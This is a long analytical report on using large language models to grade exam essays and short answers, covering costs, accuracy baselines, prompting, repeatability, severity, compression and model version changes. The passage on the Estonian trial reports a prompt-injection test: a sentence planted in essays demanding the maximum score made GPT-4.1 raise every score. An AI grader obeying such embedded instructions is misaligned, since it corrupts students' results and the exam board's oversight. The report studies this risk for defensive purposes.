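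Croatia's national exam centre, NCVVO, publishes what it pays people for similar work. Its *Odluka o naknadi ocjenjivačima ispita državne mature u školskoj godini 2024./2025* (2025) lists rates that include €4.07 after tax for an essay in Croatian and €3.08 for a summary. A year later, its *Odluka o imenovanju stručnjaka iz područja edukacijske rehabilitacije, logopedije, psihologije* (2026) still gives a rate of €4.07 per essay for specialists who score the exams of students with special arrangements. The essay rate is about 180 times the price of the LLM, although a Croatian school-leaving essay is a different task from an Estonian one in grade 9.

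Poland pays more. The Polish Ministry of Education's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie warunków wynagradzania egzaminatorów* (2025) sets the fee for a school-leaving essay at 0.68% of a teacher's base salary. That is about 42 zł, or roughly €10, using the 2025 base of 6,211 zł from the ministry's *Wysokość minimalnych stawek wynagrodzenia zasadniczego* (2025). The fee leaves out the overheads of human scoring. Team leaders receive another 13% of the team's pay and the examiners who verify the marking share 12%, which brings the cost to about 53 zł per essay.

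The $20 also leaves out what a board still has to pay people to score anchor answers, audit the results and hear appeals. The table gives a rough cost calculation for Estonia's 7,672 essays from 2024 at the Croatian rate. It assumes that two people each score 300 anchor answers in advance wherever a machine is involved, and it allows €250 for the LLM because these essays are longer than those in the trial.

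| Arrangement | Human scores to pay for | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters, third review for 8.5% | 15,996 | €65,100 | – |
| One human rater and an LLM, third review for 8.5% | 8,924 | €36,600 | 44% |
| One human rater and an LLM, third review for 25% | 10,190 | €41,700 | 36% |
| LLM alone, human audit of 10% | 1,367 | €5,800 | 91% |

The price of the LLM hardly matters in any of these arrangements. Almost all of the remaining cost is human work, so the saving depends on how many scores people still have to give. If the LLM and the human rater disagree more often than two human raters do, the additional third reviews reduce the saving.

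Appeals could matter just as much. If students trusted a machine less and appealed twice as often, there would be 96 more cases. If each cost about as much as an English review, around £45, they would add some €5,000 and nearly double the cost of the cheapest arrangement.

The table also leaves out the cost of staff time to compare models and prompts, legal review, and security tests, for instance against students who hide instructions to the LLM in their essays. These costs are higher per script for small exams, which can't spread them over many thousands of scripts. For Latin, Greek and several other subjects, Croatia pays each rater a flat €30.80 in total, so even a modest validation study would cost more than the human scoring that the LLM would replace.

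### Comparing like with like

An LLM has to do at least as well as the process it would replace, not as well as a perfect rater, and that process differs between exams. If one rater's random errors are typically three points, the average of two raters is typically off by 2.1. An LLM exactly as accurate as one rater would therefore make scores less accurate if it replaced both Estonian raters, but not in England, where most students receive one examiner's mark. If the LLM replaces only one of two raters, the board should compare the average of human and LLM with the average of two humans.

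The usual way to calculate the human baseline can also put the machine at a disadvantage. Karjus and colleagues used the average of two raters' scores as the reference and measured how far each rater was from it. But each rater's own score is half of that average. If the two give 2 and 3 points, the reference is 2.5 and each is only half a point away. An equally accurate third rater or LLM, with independent errors, would on average be about 1.7 (√3) times as far from the reference. ACT avoided this problem by comparing both the engine and the second rater with the first rater.

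English exam boards could make the comparison by giving an LLM the seeds they already give their examiners and calculating how often its marks lead to the definitive grade. A result of 0.60 would be better than human marking in the English language and literature qualification (0.52), but far worse than human marking in the mathematics qualification (0.96). The seeds would have to cover the whole range of marks, including zero and full marks, as Rhead and colleagues also recommend for human marking. If the seeds' marks all lie between 3 and 7 out of 10, a grader that avoids extreme scores will look better than it is.

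## Setting up an LLM grader and checking its accuracy

Once a board knows how closely its human raters agree, it can compare an LLM's scores with theirs in the same way. The result depends on how the board sets up the grader as well as on the model. The 2026 conference paper *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* reports a test in which GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. The researchers used a rubric-based prompt, scored examples and repeated attempts at each score. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as QWK does, was between 0.731 and 0.754 in three batches. When the researchers removed both the context in the prompts and human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the prompt. If people were correcting the model as it worked, their corrections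 may also have raised the earlier figures.

### Writing the prompt

A grading prompt usually names the exam, repeats the question, states the rubric, includes the student's answer and specifies the output format. In the Estonian trial, Karjus and colleagues told the models that a 9th grader had written the essay, summarised the texts the student could draw on and listed the conditions for each score from 0 to 3. They also added rules that human raters would learn in training, such as counting repeated mistakes of the same type only once.

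Adding detail to the prompt does not always help. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tried 27 prompts on 153 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used three models available in March 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts differed in how much of the rubric they contained, what they said about the usual spread of marks, and whether they told the model to mark directly, mark criterion by criterion or choose a degree class first.

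Including the full rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made almost no difference to the other two models. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and the best one for GPT-5.4 had only a summary of the grade boundaries. Telling the models how often each grade normally occurs reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark. Adding an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle did not improve any model's average accuracy. Karjus and colleagues also found that a stricter prompt had little effect, reducing GPT-4.1's average leniency on the 12th-grade essays only from 4.68 points out of 27 to 4.27.

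A school exam may still need its rubric despite these results. University marking criteria often leave a lot to the marker's judgement, whereas the Estonian rubric specifies how many spelling mistakes lose a student a point, a number a model could not guess. Li and colleagues noticed stronger agreement in studies that supplied a detailed rubric and examples, although they compared separate studies rather than testing prompts side by side. A board that dropped the rubric to get a slightly better match would also struggle to tell a student which rules the grader had applied.

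A board also can't rely on a prompt that worked elsewhere. In the Corsi study, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. How the prompts ranked at one university barely predicted how they ranked at another, with correlations between −0.61 and 0.53 and a median close to zero. Some of this is noise, because the comparison used only 27 complete assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham. A board that picks the best of 27 prompts on so few answers has the same problem, and may choose one that did best by chance.

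### Adding scored examples

With zero-shot prompting, the model receives instructions but no scored answers. Few-shot prompting adds a few answers with their correct scores. In grading research, chain-of-thought prompting also explains step by step why each example earned its score.

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, compared prompts without examples, with examples, and with examples plus explanations. Six models, from Amazon's inexpensive Nova Lite to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 188 short written answers and 124 interview transcripts in which aspiring American school principals explained how they would hire teachers. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from differences between raters or chance.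 On the written answers, adding examples raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, and adding examples with explanations raised it by 0.10. The weakest models gained most. Claude Sonnet 4 gained at most 0.03 and GPT-5 at most 0.06, so examples may matter less as models improve.

More examples did not always help older models. In a 2024 experiment by Chamieh and colleagues, adding examples improved none of the GPT models and often made them worse. Hardy (2026) cites the experiment in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, which pools 890 results from studies in which language models scored short answers by American schoolchildren.

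Anchor answers are an obvious source of examples because experts have already agreed on their scores. The board must leave those answers out of the accuracy test, since the model has seen the correct scores. The board should also check the examples for misleading patterns. If every top-scoring example is twice as long as the others, the model may give longer answers higher scores.

### One request or several

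A model can score a nine-criterion rubric in one request or, as in the Estonian trial, in nine requests, one for each criterion. Using nine requests keeps the scores separate. It also keeps each prompt short, which helps because models can miss instructions in a long prompt.

Evidence is mixed on whether using a separate prompt for each criterion improves accuracy. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 631 answers written in German by university students. The medical tasks had between 12 and 20 criteria, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions such as whether the student had named a particular diagnosis. On these tasks, prompts that asked for one criterion at a time most often gave the best results. On the economics tasks, which had only six or seven criteria,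 prompts that included a transcript of the human raters' training meeting did about as well as single-criterion prompts. Separate prompts slightly improved the judging of coherence but not the counting of a student's arguments.

Splitting the work therefore seems most useful for long checklists. However, Baumartz and colleagues had the model score the criteria one after another in a single conversation, so it could still see its earlier scores. A board that wants to limit the halo effect has to start a new conversation for each criterion, as in Estonia.

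### Training a model on scored answers

According to Hardy, the best systems for grading short answers combine several models, each fine-tuned on scored answers to a single question. GPT-4 with a carefully written prompt did worse than the baseline programs of 2012. But a model trained on one question transfers poorly to others, so a board would need hundreds or thousands of scored answers for each new question.

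Hardy's analysis also found lower agreement for GPT-style models, which process text from left to right, than for models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides at once. All 890 results come from the same ten questions in a 2012 competition, and Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of the effects, not their size. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a BERT model has to learn from scored answers before it can grade, whereas researchers often only prompt GPT-style models. The analysis adjusts for differences in training but may not fully remove their effect.

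A trained grader need not be large. Karjus and colleagues fitted simple statistical models for the five language criteria, using features such as the number of corrections a grammar checker made. These models matched or beat the LLMs, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and formatting, and the punctuation model needed only three features. Part of this advantage comes from the scale, because the statistical models could predict 1.5 but the LLMs had to choose a whole number. If the two human raters gave 1 and 2, an LLM had to be off by at least half a point. Still, an exam board could sensibly use a small trained model to grade punctuation and an LLM to grade the argument.

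Models with extra training in a subject had no advantage over general models in the German study. Baumartz and colleagues included one for medicine and one for economics. Both were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama 3.3, which produced the best result most often.

### Combining several models

If a second human rater makes scores more accurate, a second and third model might do the same. Averaging helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Suppose *k* equally accurate graders each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at *r*. The variance of the average's error is then

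σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

Averaging the marks of three graders reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are unrelated. Corsi and colleagues found that the errors of their three models correlated at 0.74 to 0.78, even after they removed the part predictable from the human mark. At a correlation of 0.76, averaging would reduce the typical remaining error by only 8%. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

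The weighted average of the three models therefore did no better than the best single model at any of the universities. It did protect against choosing the wrong model, because GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest at the other two. A board cannot treat agreement between models as proof that a score is right, because the three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they matched the human marks least.

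### How many runs and how many human scores

Rubin and Grissom propose a test in four stages:

1. Write one rubric for people and models, with definitions, instructions and examples.
2. Set aside a quarter of the answers for trying out prompts, and check that the models can follow the instructions.
3. Score the remaining answers with several models and types of prompt.
4. Check whether the output is valid, whether the scores have a similar average and spread to the human ones, how closely they agree with human scores, and how uncertain the model is.

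Checking for valid output matters in a large exam. The better models in their study returned complete scores within the permitted scale about 99% of the time. With 100,000 answers, that would leave about 1,000 without a usable score, and the board would need a procedure for them. The models' self-reported confidence ratings were little use, since about nine in ten were between 0.6 and 1. Corsi and colleagues also found such ratings uninformative. The variation in a model's scores from run to run is a better guide to which answers a person should re-read.

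Rubin and Grissom scored the trial answers 50 times with each model to see how many runs it took for the average to settle. About ten were enough. Other set-ups may need fewer, and a board can cheaply repeat the experiment on its own answers. Averaging removes only the model's random variation, not its leniency or severity.

They also asked how many answers people must score to measure agreement between a model and human raters. For the written answers, scoring 8% to 30% of the test set, depending on the criterion, gave an agreement figure within 5% of that for the full set. These percentages do not carry over to a large exam, because precision depends on the number of answers scored rather than their share of the total. The test set contained about 141 answers, so the percentages amount to roughly 11 to 42 answers.

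Even those numbers are too optimistic for a board, because the researchers averaged the results from 50 random samples of each size. A board will have only one sample, and its result may differ from that average. The table shows the range that would contain the correlations from 19 out of 20 samples if the true correlation between machine and human scores were 0.80.

| Answers with a human score | Correlation the board would probably find |
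|---|---|
| 11 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| 42 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| 300 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 11 answers, a good grader could easily fail the usual threshold of 0.70, and a poor one could pass it. The 300 anchor answers in the earlier cost comparison would be enough to check the grader on one question, but not necessarily for every group of students who answered it.

Rubin and Grissom report that GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human raters agreed with each other. That comparison favours the models, because an average of several raters contains less random error than a single rater's score. A fairer test would compare the model and one human rater each with the average of the remaining raters. Agreement was lower on rubric criteria about how convincing the reasoning was than on criteria about whether the answer mentioned something specific.

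### The Estonian trial

Karjus and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 to score the essays of two year groups. The table gives the average error on the 27-point scale and the average shift, where a plus sign means the model was more lenient than the human raters.

| Year group | Model | Average error | Average shift | Within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 9 | GPT-4o | 2.66 | +0.46 | 67% |
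| Grade 9 | o4-mini | 2.68 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Grade 9 | GPT-4.1 | 2.94 | +1.71 | 64% |
| Grade 9 | Gemini 2 Flash | 2.95 | −1.11 | 61% |
| Grade 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.24 | −3.66 | 46% |
| Grade 12 | Gemini 2 Flash | 3.35 | +1.73 | 55% |
| Grade 12 | GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | 4.69 | +4.27 | 39% |
| Grade 12 | GPT-4.1 | 4.97 | +4.68 | 36% |

The last column is a lenient measure, because the human range for an essay can be much wider than the gap between the two raters' totals. The researchers added up the lower of the two raters' scores on each criterion to get the bottom of the range, and the higher scores to get the top. If two raters differ by one point on each of the nine criteria, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other, their totals could be 13 and 14, but the range would run from 9 to 18. GPT-4.1's scores still fell outside the human range for 64% of the 12th-grade essays.

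Karjus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models always stayed within the human range, which their own table contradicts. Their claim that the models are comparable to human raters holds better for some criteria, such as vocabulary, on which those raters often disagreed with each other.

GPT-4.1's average error in grade 12 was barely larger than its average shift, so nearly all its errors went in the same direction. Subtracting a fixed number of points would therefore remove much of the error, but the board would have to estimate that number separately for each exam. The same model was only 1.71 points too lenient in grade 9, with a very similar rubric, and Gemini 2 Flash was too severe in one year group and too lenient in the other.

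The researchers call these shifts "bias", but they tested only for leniency and severity and did not compare groups of students. They also tested for prompt injection, in which a student's text contains instructions to the model. They inserted a sentence demanding the maximum score into 100 essays from grade 9, and GPT-4.1 raised every score by at least two points and the average by 6.43. The grading prompt contained no defence against such instructions.

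### Psychology essays at three universities

The prompt experiment by Corsi and colleagues was part of a larger project on marking at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported results from the project in May 2026. It covers the same 761 assignments as their paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the prompts and tested the models on the other 608. The table gives the results for the weighted average of the three models.

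| University | Same degree class as the human mark | QWK | Average error in marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 0.61 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 0.42 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 0.34 | 8.3 |

At Cambridge, 53% of the assignments had a human mark in the 60s, which corresponds to an upper second-class degree. A grader that gave every assignment 65 without reading it would have matched the human degree class 53% of the time, only ten percentage points less than the models. At Manchester Metropolitan it would have matched 36% of the time, one point more than the models. The models' marks there still contained some information about quality, since they correlated with the human marks at 0.39.

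The models came close to such a guess because they pulled marks towards the middle. Assignments with a human mark between 60 and 64 received about the right mark. First-class work, with a mark of 70 or more, received almost 12 marks too few, and work below 50 received almost 12 too many. When two assignments' human marks differed by ten, the models' marks typically differed by about three. Random errors in the human marks account for part of this through regression to the mean, but the study can't be used to estimate how much, because it had only one agreed human mark for each assignment.

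The lack of a second human mark also makes it hard to explain the differences between universities. Corsi and colleagues found that Nottingham had the narrowest range of marks, which contradicts the University of Cambridge's suggestion that the models did best at Cambridge because its marks had the narrowest range. They also found that the mix of grades explained only 12% of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge, and that the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on work of the same class. The assignments there may have been harder for the models to judge, or the human marks may have been less consistent.

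The university also describes the models as too sensitive to length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text and found that these, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging three models removes random variation and so exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the figure for each model alone was still above 30%. Sentence complexity affected only the machine marks. The evidence on length is less clear. Longer and more detailed work gained about one mark from people and slightly less from the models, but the machine marks were closer together, so each mark made more difference to an assignment's rank.

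Staff and students had objections that better accuracy would not resolve. Many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work, and staff feared a loss of trust, motivation and professional judgement. In focus groups, both found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback of the same length, but some thought less of the AI feedback once they knew its source. ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that supported the project, recommends that people keep authority over the final mark and that universities discuss specific uses with staff and students before adopting them.

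### Why the results differ so much

One reason is that researchers can report the best result or the typical one. Baumartz and colleagues replaced one human rater at a time with an LLM and checked whether agreement within the group fell. For 91 of the 103 criteria, they found at least one model and prompt that could replace a rater without lowering agreement. But they tried about 200 combinations of model, prompt and replaced rater for each criterion, and only 14.6% of all attempts succeeded. These figures are for single models, although the paper's title mentions "ensembles".

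With so many attempts, some will succeed by luck, and the researchers did not check the successful ones on fresh answers. A rater who often disagrees with everyone else is also easy to replace. In the economics task on energy saving, one rater's judgements differed noticeably from the others', and agreement on whether students had reached a clear conclusion was barely better than chance, so almost any replacement would have improved it. The study therefore shows that a suitable grader probably exists for many criteria, but a board still has to find it and then check it on answers that were not used to select it.

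Selective reporting has a similar effect across the field. Hardy found that nearly all other studies of the same ten short-answer questions either left out QWK or did not report results for all ten, and he accuses researchers of hiding poor results. Li and colleagues are milder in their criticism of research on essay grading, saying that computer scientists often publish their best result while education researchers are more likely to give the full range. They did not average the results of their 65 studies because the studies used different statistics and reported them differently.

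Small decisions about the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. In an essay study by Lee and colleagues, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset. On several of Hardy's questions, results varied more between studies and training methods than between models. He also gives an example where changing a single word about the student's race changed ChatGPT's score for the same text.

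Models also agreed less with human raters on reading questions, where students had to interpret a text, than on science questions. Hardy found no link between how much human raters disagreed on a question and how difficult it was for the models. Some questions that people scored very consistently were among the hardest for the models, so a board may not be able to identify the difficult questions from its raters' disagreements. The German study found that LLMs could more easily replace a rater on tasks where people disagreed, but only because the standard they had to meet was lower.

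Finally, the Estonian trial used models from 2024 and 2025, and the university study used three from early 2026. More capable models have since replaced them all. In the studies that Li and colleagues collected, GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, so the older figures probably underestimate what current models can do. But newer models are not always more accurate. In the Estonian trial, o4-mini was the newest type of model and did no better than GPT-4o. A board considering a new model can test it on the same human-scored answers, as long as nobody has used them to adjust the prompt.

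## Testing whether the grader is stable and uses the human scale

A single accuracy figure can hide several faults in an LLM grader. The grader may give the same essay 14 points one day and 17 the next, score every essay three points too low, or bunch its scores in the middle of the scale. It may also pass every test and then score differently when the supplier updates the model. Each fault needs a different remedy, so an exam board has to test separately for repeatability, severity, compression and version changes.

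### Temperature and repeated runs

To generate a score, an LLM calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely score, so the essay gets a 3 every time. At temperature 1 it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the essay gets a 4 in two runs out of five on average.

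Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models grade 180 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course three times at that setting. For the ranking of the reports, the intraclass correlation between runs was at least 0.67 with Grok 4.1 Fast but below 0.50, which they call poor, with GPT-oss-120b. Because the wording of the prompt also affects scores, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing several prompts with the same meaning. It also recommends using the supplier's API, where researchers can select an exact model version, instead of a chat website.

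With some newer models, the board has little choice of temperature. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) notes that the GPT-5.4 models accept a temperature setting only with reasoning switched off, and that Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3. Frohn, of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, tested these models on 900 conversations in which high school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Three people had judged each student against two or three criteria. At temperature 1, the scores from each of four models agreed almost perfectly from run to run (kappa 0.89 to 0.97), but agreed much less well with the human majority (0.70 to 0.76).

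Taking the majority of seven runs instead of a single run raised agreement with the raters by at most 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Using a better model was more accurate and cost less. One run of Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a kappa of 0.79 and cost $3.88 per thousand judgements, while seven runs of GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.77 and would cost about $6.65. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the smallest model's kappa from 0.75 to 0.56, so the most repeatable setting is not always the most accurate. Frohn's criteria were all yes-or-no judgements, and scores on a longer scale have more room to vary.

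### Splitting the variation among its sources

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for dividing the variation in scores among raters, tasks and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every essay, a column for every grader and several repeated scores in each cell. If all graders score some essays higher than others, the essays differ in quality, which is what the exam should measure. If the scores in one column are lower than the rest, that grader is more severe. A grader may also be unusually generous to one essay, and the scores within a cell may differ from run to run.

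*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) filled in such a table. The audit, published in August 2026, covers 2,377 essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from the four ASAP sets that consist of essays. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored the Portuguese essays three times each at temperature 0.7, and eleven of them also scored the English ones. The ENEM rubric has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, for a maximum of 1,000. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

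Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, pre-registered the audit, which means fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The evidence for this timing is a record that Sunkavalli controls, because the copy on a public registry appeared only after data collection.

The table breaks down the variation in the ENEM scores. The last column is the square root of each variance, which gives the typical size of that effect in points.

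| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Severity of the model | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Disagreement between models on particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated runs of the same model | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |
| Essay question, including models' reactions to it | 1,081 | 4.5% | 33 |

The choice of model accounted for more than twice as much variance as random variation between runs. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the model, but barely changed how severely each model graded.

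### Severity that correlations miss

Compared with the human scores, the models ranged from 30 points too lenient (Llama 3.3) to 189 points too severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6). But every model's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both reached .53, although Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower. An exam board choosing by correlation would have no reason to prefer either model, but many more students would fail with Sonnet.

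The ENEM reference scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters, so these scores can't show exactly how far a model is from the official standard. But the 219-point spread doesn't depend on them, because it compares the models with each other. Unreliable reference scores probably also lowered the correlations. On the English essays, the best models correlated with one trained rater at .51 to .69, compared with .62 to .77 for the other trained rater.

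Those two raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models will naturally spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for this, Sunkavalli still found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the raters.

*Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) found a smaller contrast between people and models. Ten LLMs and two certified raters scored 120 Chinese texts by 30 American college students on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, which jointly estimates each student's ability, each task's difficulty and each rater's severity. A board can use it even when each rater scores only some of the answers, because a rater who happens to get weak students will not look severe.

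The Rasch model measures severity in logits. A student's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores are 2.7 times lower with a rater who is one logit more severe. In the preprint *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025), Gemini 2.0 was the most severe of the twelve raters, at 1.25 logits above their average. Eight of the ten LLMs were within 0.4 logits of that average, while the two human raters were 0.61 logits apart. One of the human raters had given the LLMs scored examples and guidance, which may have brought the models' standards closer together. The sample is too small for ranking models, according to the published version, and all ten are now outdated.

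Severity also depends on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the models from lenient to severe hardly changed (rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five changed some models' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations.

In Estonia, a stricter prompt had made little difference to GPT-4.1. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, found a much larger effect on two computer science exams. A short introduction telling the model to be a strict grader raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weight models to 8 points or more, and three models stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit, including "never give partial credit", caused these problems. The severity of the leading commercial models also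 changed, but their errors stayed below 8 points.

A grader can be fair overall and still be too severe on one criterion. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar one point too low on a scale from 1 to 5, but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. A board that reports subscores would have to correct each criterion separately. Severity may also differ between groups of students, which needs a separate test.

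Sunkavalli expected severity to affect which model a board would choose, but found no evidence of this. Sunkavalli estimated each model's severity on half of the essays, corrected the scores on the other half, and ranked the models by QWK before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of models swapped order in the ranking, but the largest change was 0.029, below the 0.107 that random corrections could produce. The test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.11.

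### Why more runs leave the bias in place

The average of *k* runs still contains the model's whole bias, so its typical error is

√(bias² + repeat variance ÷ *k*)

If a model is 60 points too severe and has the audit's repeat variance of 1,877, its typical error is √(3,600 + 1,877) = 74 points for one run and √(3,600 + 188) = 62 points after averaging ten. Averaging more runs would not bring the error below 60 points.

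This illustration omits disagreement specific to each essay, which more runs of the same model can't remove either. Including the audit's figure of 3,471 for this disagreement raises the error to 95 points for one run and 85 for ten. A board that corrected the bias and ran the model only once would have an error of 73 points, at a tenth of the scoring price of ten runs.

The actual errors in the audit were larger, partly because the models shared some errors and partly because the human scores also contained errors. With three runs averaged, the models' scores were typically between 165 and 243 points from the reference score. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the models would be as accurate as a second trained rater, but the best model was that accurate on only one of the four English essay questions.

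### Compression and regression to the mean

The models in the audit scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores, and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. LLMs similarly gave middling marks to psychology essays at Cambridge. Errors in the human scores would produce part of the ENEM pattern even with a perfect grader, so it is weaker evidence of scale compression than it looks.

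The fifth of essays that a human rater scores highest includes some that the rater scored too generously. A perfect grader would give these essays lower scores and so appear too harsh on strong work. This effect, called regression to the mean, would also make the grader appear too lenient on weak work.

Sunkavalli separated the two explanations using the English essays, which have scores from two raters. He used the first rater's score to classify essays as weak or strong, and compared the models with the second rater's score. A lucky score from the first rater then doesn't make a model look harsh, because the second rater's errors are independent of it. All 11 models still compressed the scale on two of the four essay questions. Another question showed no compression, and on the long narratives most models separated weak and strong essays more than the human raters did. A board can run the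 same check if two people independently score each of its anchor answers.

Comparing the spread of LLM and human scores is a simpler test. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the human scores on one set of American essays had a standard deviation of 1.01. Llama 3.1 70B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 with a short prompt and 0.91 with the full rubric. Some narrowing is normal, because random errors widen the spread of human scores. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.70, the true scores have √0.70, or 84%, of the spread of the human scores. By that standard, the scores from the short prompt were compressed, at 71% of the human spread, and those from the full rubric were not, at 90%.

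Jiao and colleagues saw no clear sign of compression in any of their ten LLMs. They suspected that the two human raters slightly favoured middle scores, because their scores varied less than the Rasch model predicted. The lower variation could also mean that the raters were more consistent.

Better prompts may reduce compression. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant material for each essay and has several LLM instances debate the score. On essays with the highest or lowest possible human score, the average error fell from more than 1.5 points to about 1. Debate without the retrieved material helped much less. Because the researchers selected these essays for their extreme human scores, regression to the mean probably explains part of the remaining error.

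### A halo finding that reversed

A halo effect is difficult to measure because students who argue well often write better sentences too. Sunkavalli used a Rasch model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the grader. If a grader often scores essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, a shared impression has probably influenced both scores.

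In the pre-registered comparison, the LLMs seemed to show more halo than human raters, because the unexplained parts of their scores correlated at .26 on average, compared with .15 for the raters. But the LLM figure came from the Portuguese rubric and the human figure from English essays, so Sunkavalli had the models score the English essays on the same criteria as the raters. The models' correlations were then lower than the raters'. Their medians were .19 and .37 on the two essay questions, while the raters' were .36 and .47 on one and .53 and .59 on the other.

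The same human scores had produced correlations of only .00 to .26 before the models were included in the calculation. A measure that changes this much can't settle the question, which Sunkavalli considers unresolved. Sunkavalli also admits that the second check came only after the first result was known, and that a different result might not have prompted it.

The evidence for scoring each criterion in a separate request is stronger than the evidence for the comparison with people. When six inexpensive models scored 125 essays this way, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models improved. This supports the use of separate requests in the Estonian trial.

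### Other answers in the same conversation

An LLM's output depends on everything in the conversation, including answers it has already scored. Zhou and colleagues had Grok grade 50 of their reading reports in three ways: each in a new conversation, all in one conversation in alphabetical order, and all in one conversation in reverse order. The chat history shifted the grades (p < .001) and changed the ranking of the reports. The intraclass correlation between rankings with and without history was only 0.37 or 0.51, depending on the order, compared with at least 0.67 between separate runs without history.

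The researchers conclude that history moves the grading standard away from that of human experts, but their evidence is weaker. Grading without history placed 42% of the low-graded reports in the bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% with history. In a sample of 50, these differences probably amount to only one or two reports.

Putting many answers into one prompt causes a similar problem. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave small open-weight models 25 items at a time, including short student answers. When the same items appeared in different random batches, 11% to 22% of the decisions on short answers and on harmful comments changed. Larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Overall accuracy was almost the same as when the models judged one item at a time, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Voting over nine orders removed less than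 half of the changes.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each batch of students. A board can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation for every answer.

Whether a model grades a conversation turn by turn or all at once can matter more than which model does the grading. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam in which GPT-5.2 updated its assessment after every turn. Claude Fable 5 later graded 40 complete transcripts by the same rules and matched only 35% of the original grades. When GPT-5.2 also graded the complete transcripts, it matched Claude's grades in 65% of cases and was within one grade in 39 of the 40. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from switching to complete transcripts.

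### What happens when the supplier changes the model

All five changes of model version in Sunkavalli's audit shifted the ENEM scores by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
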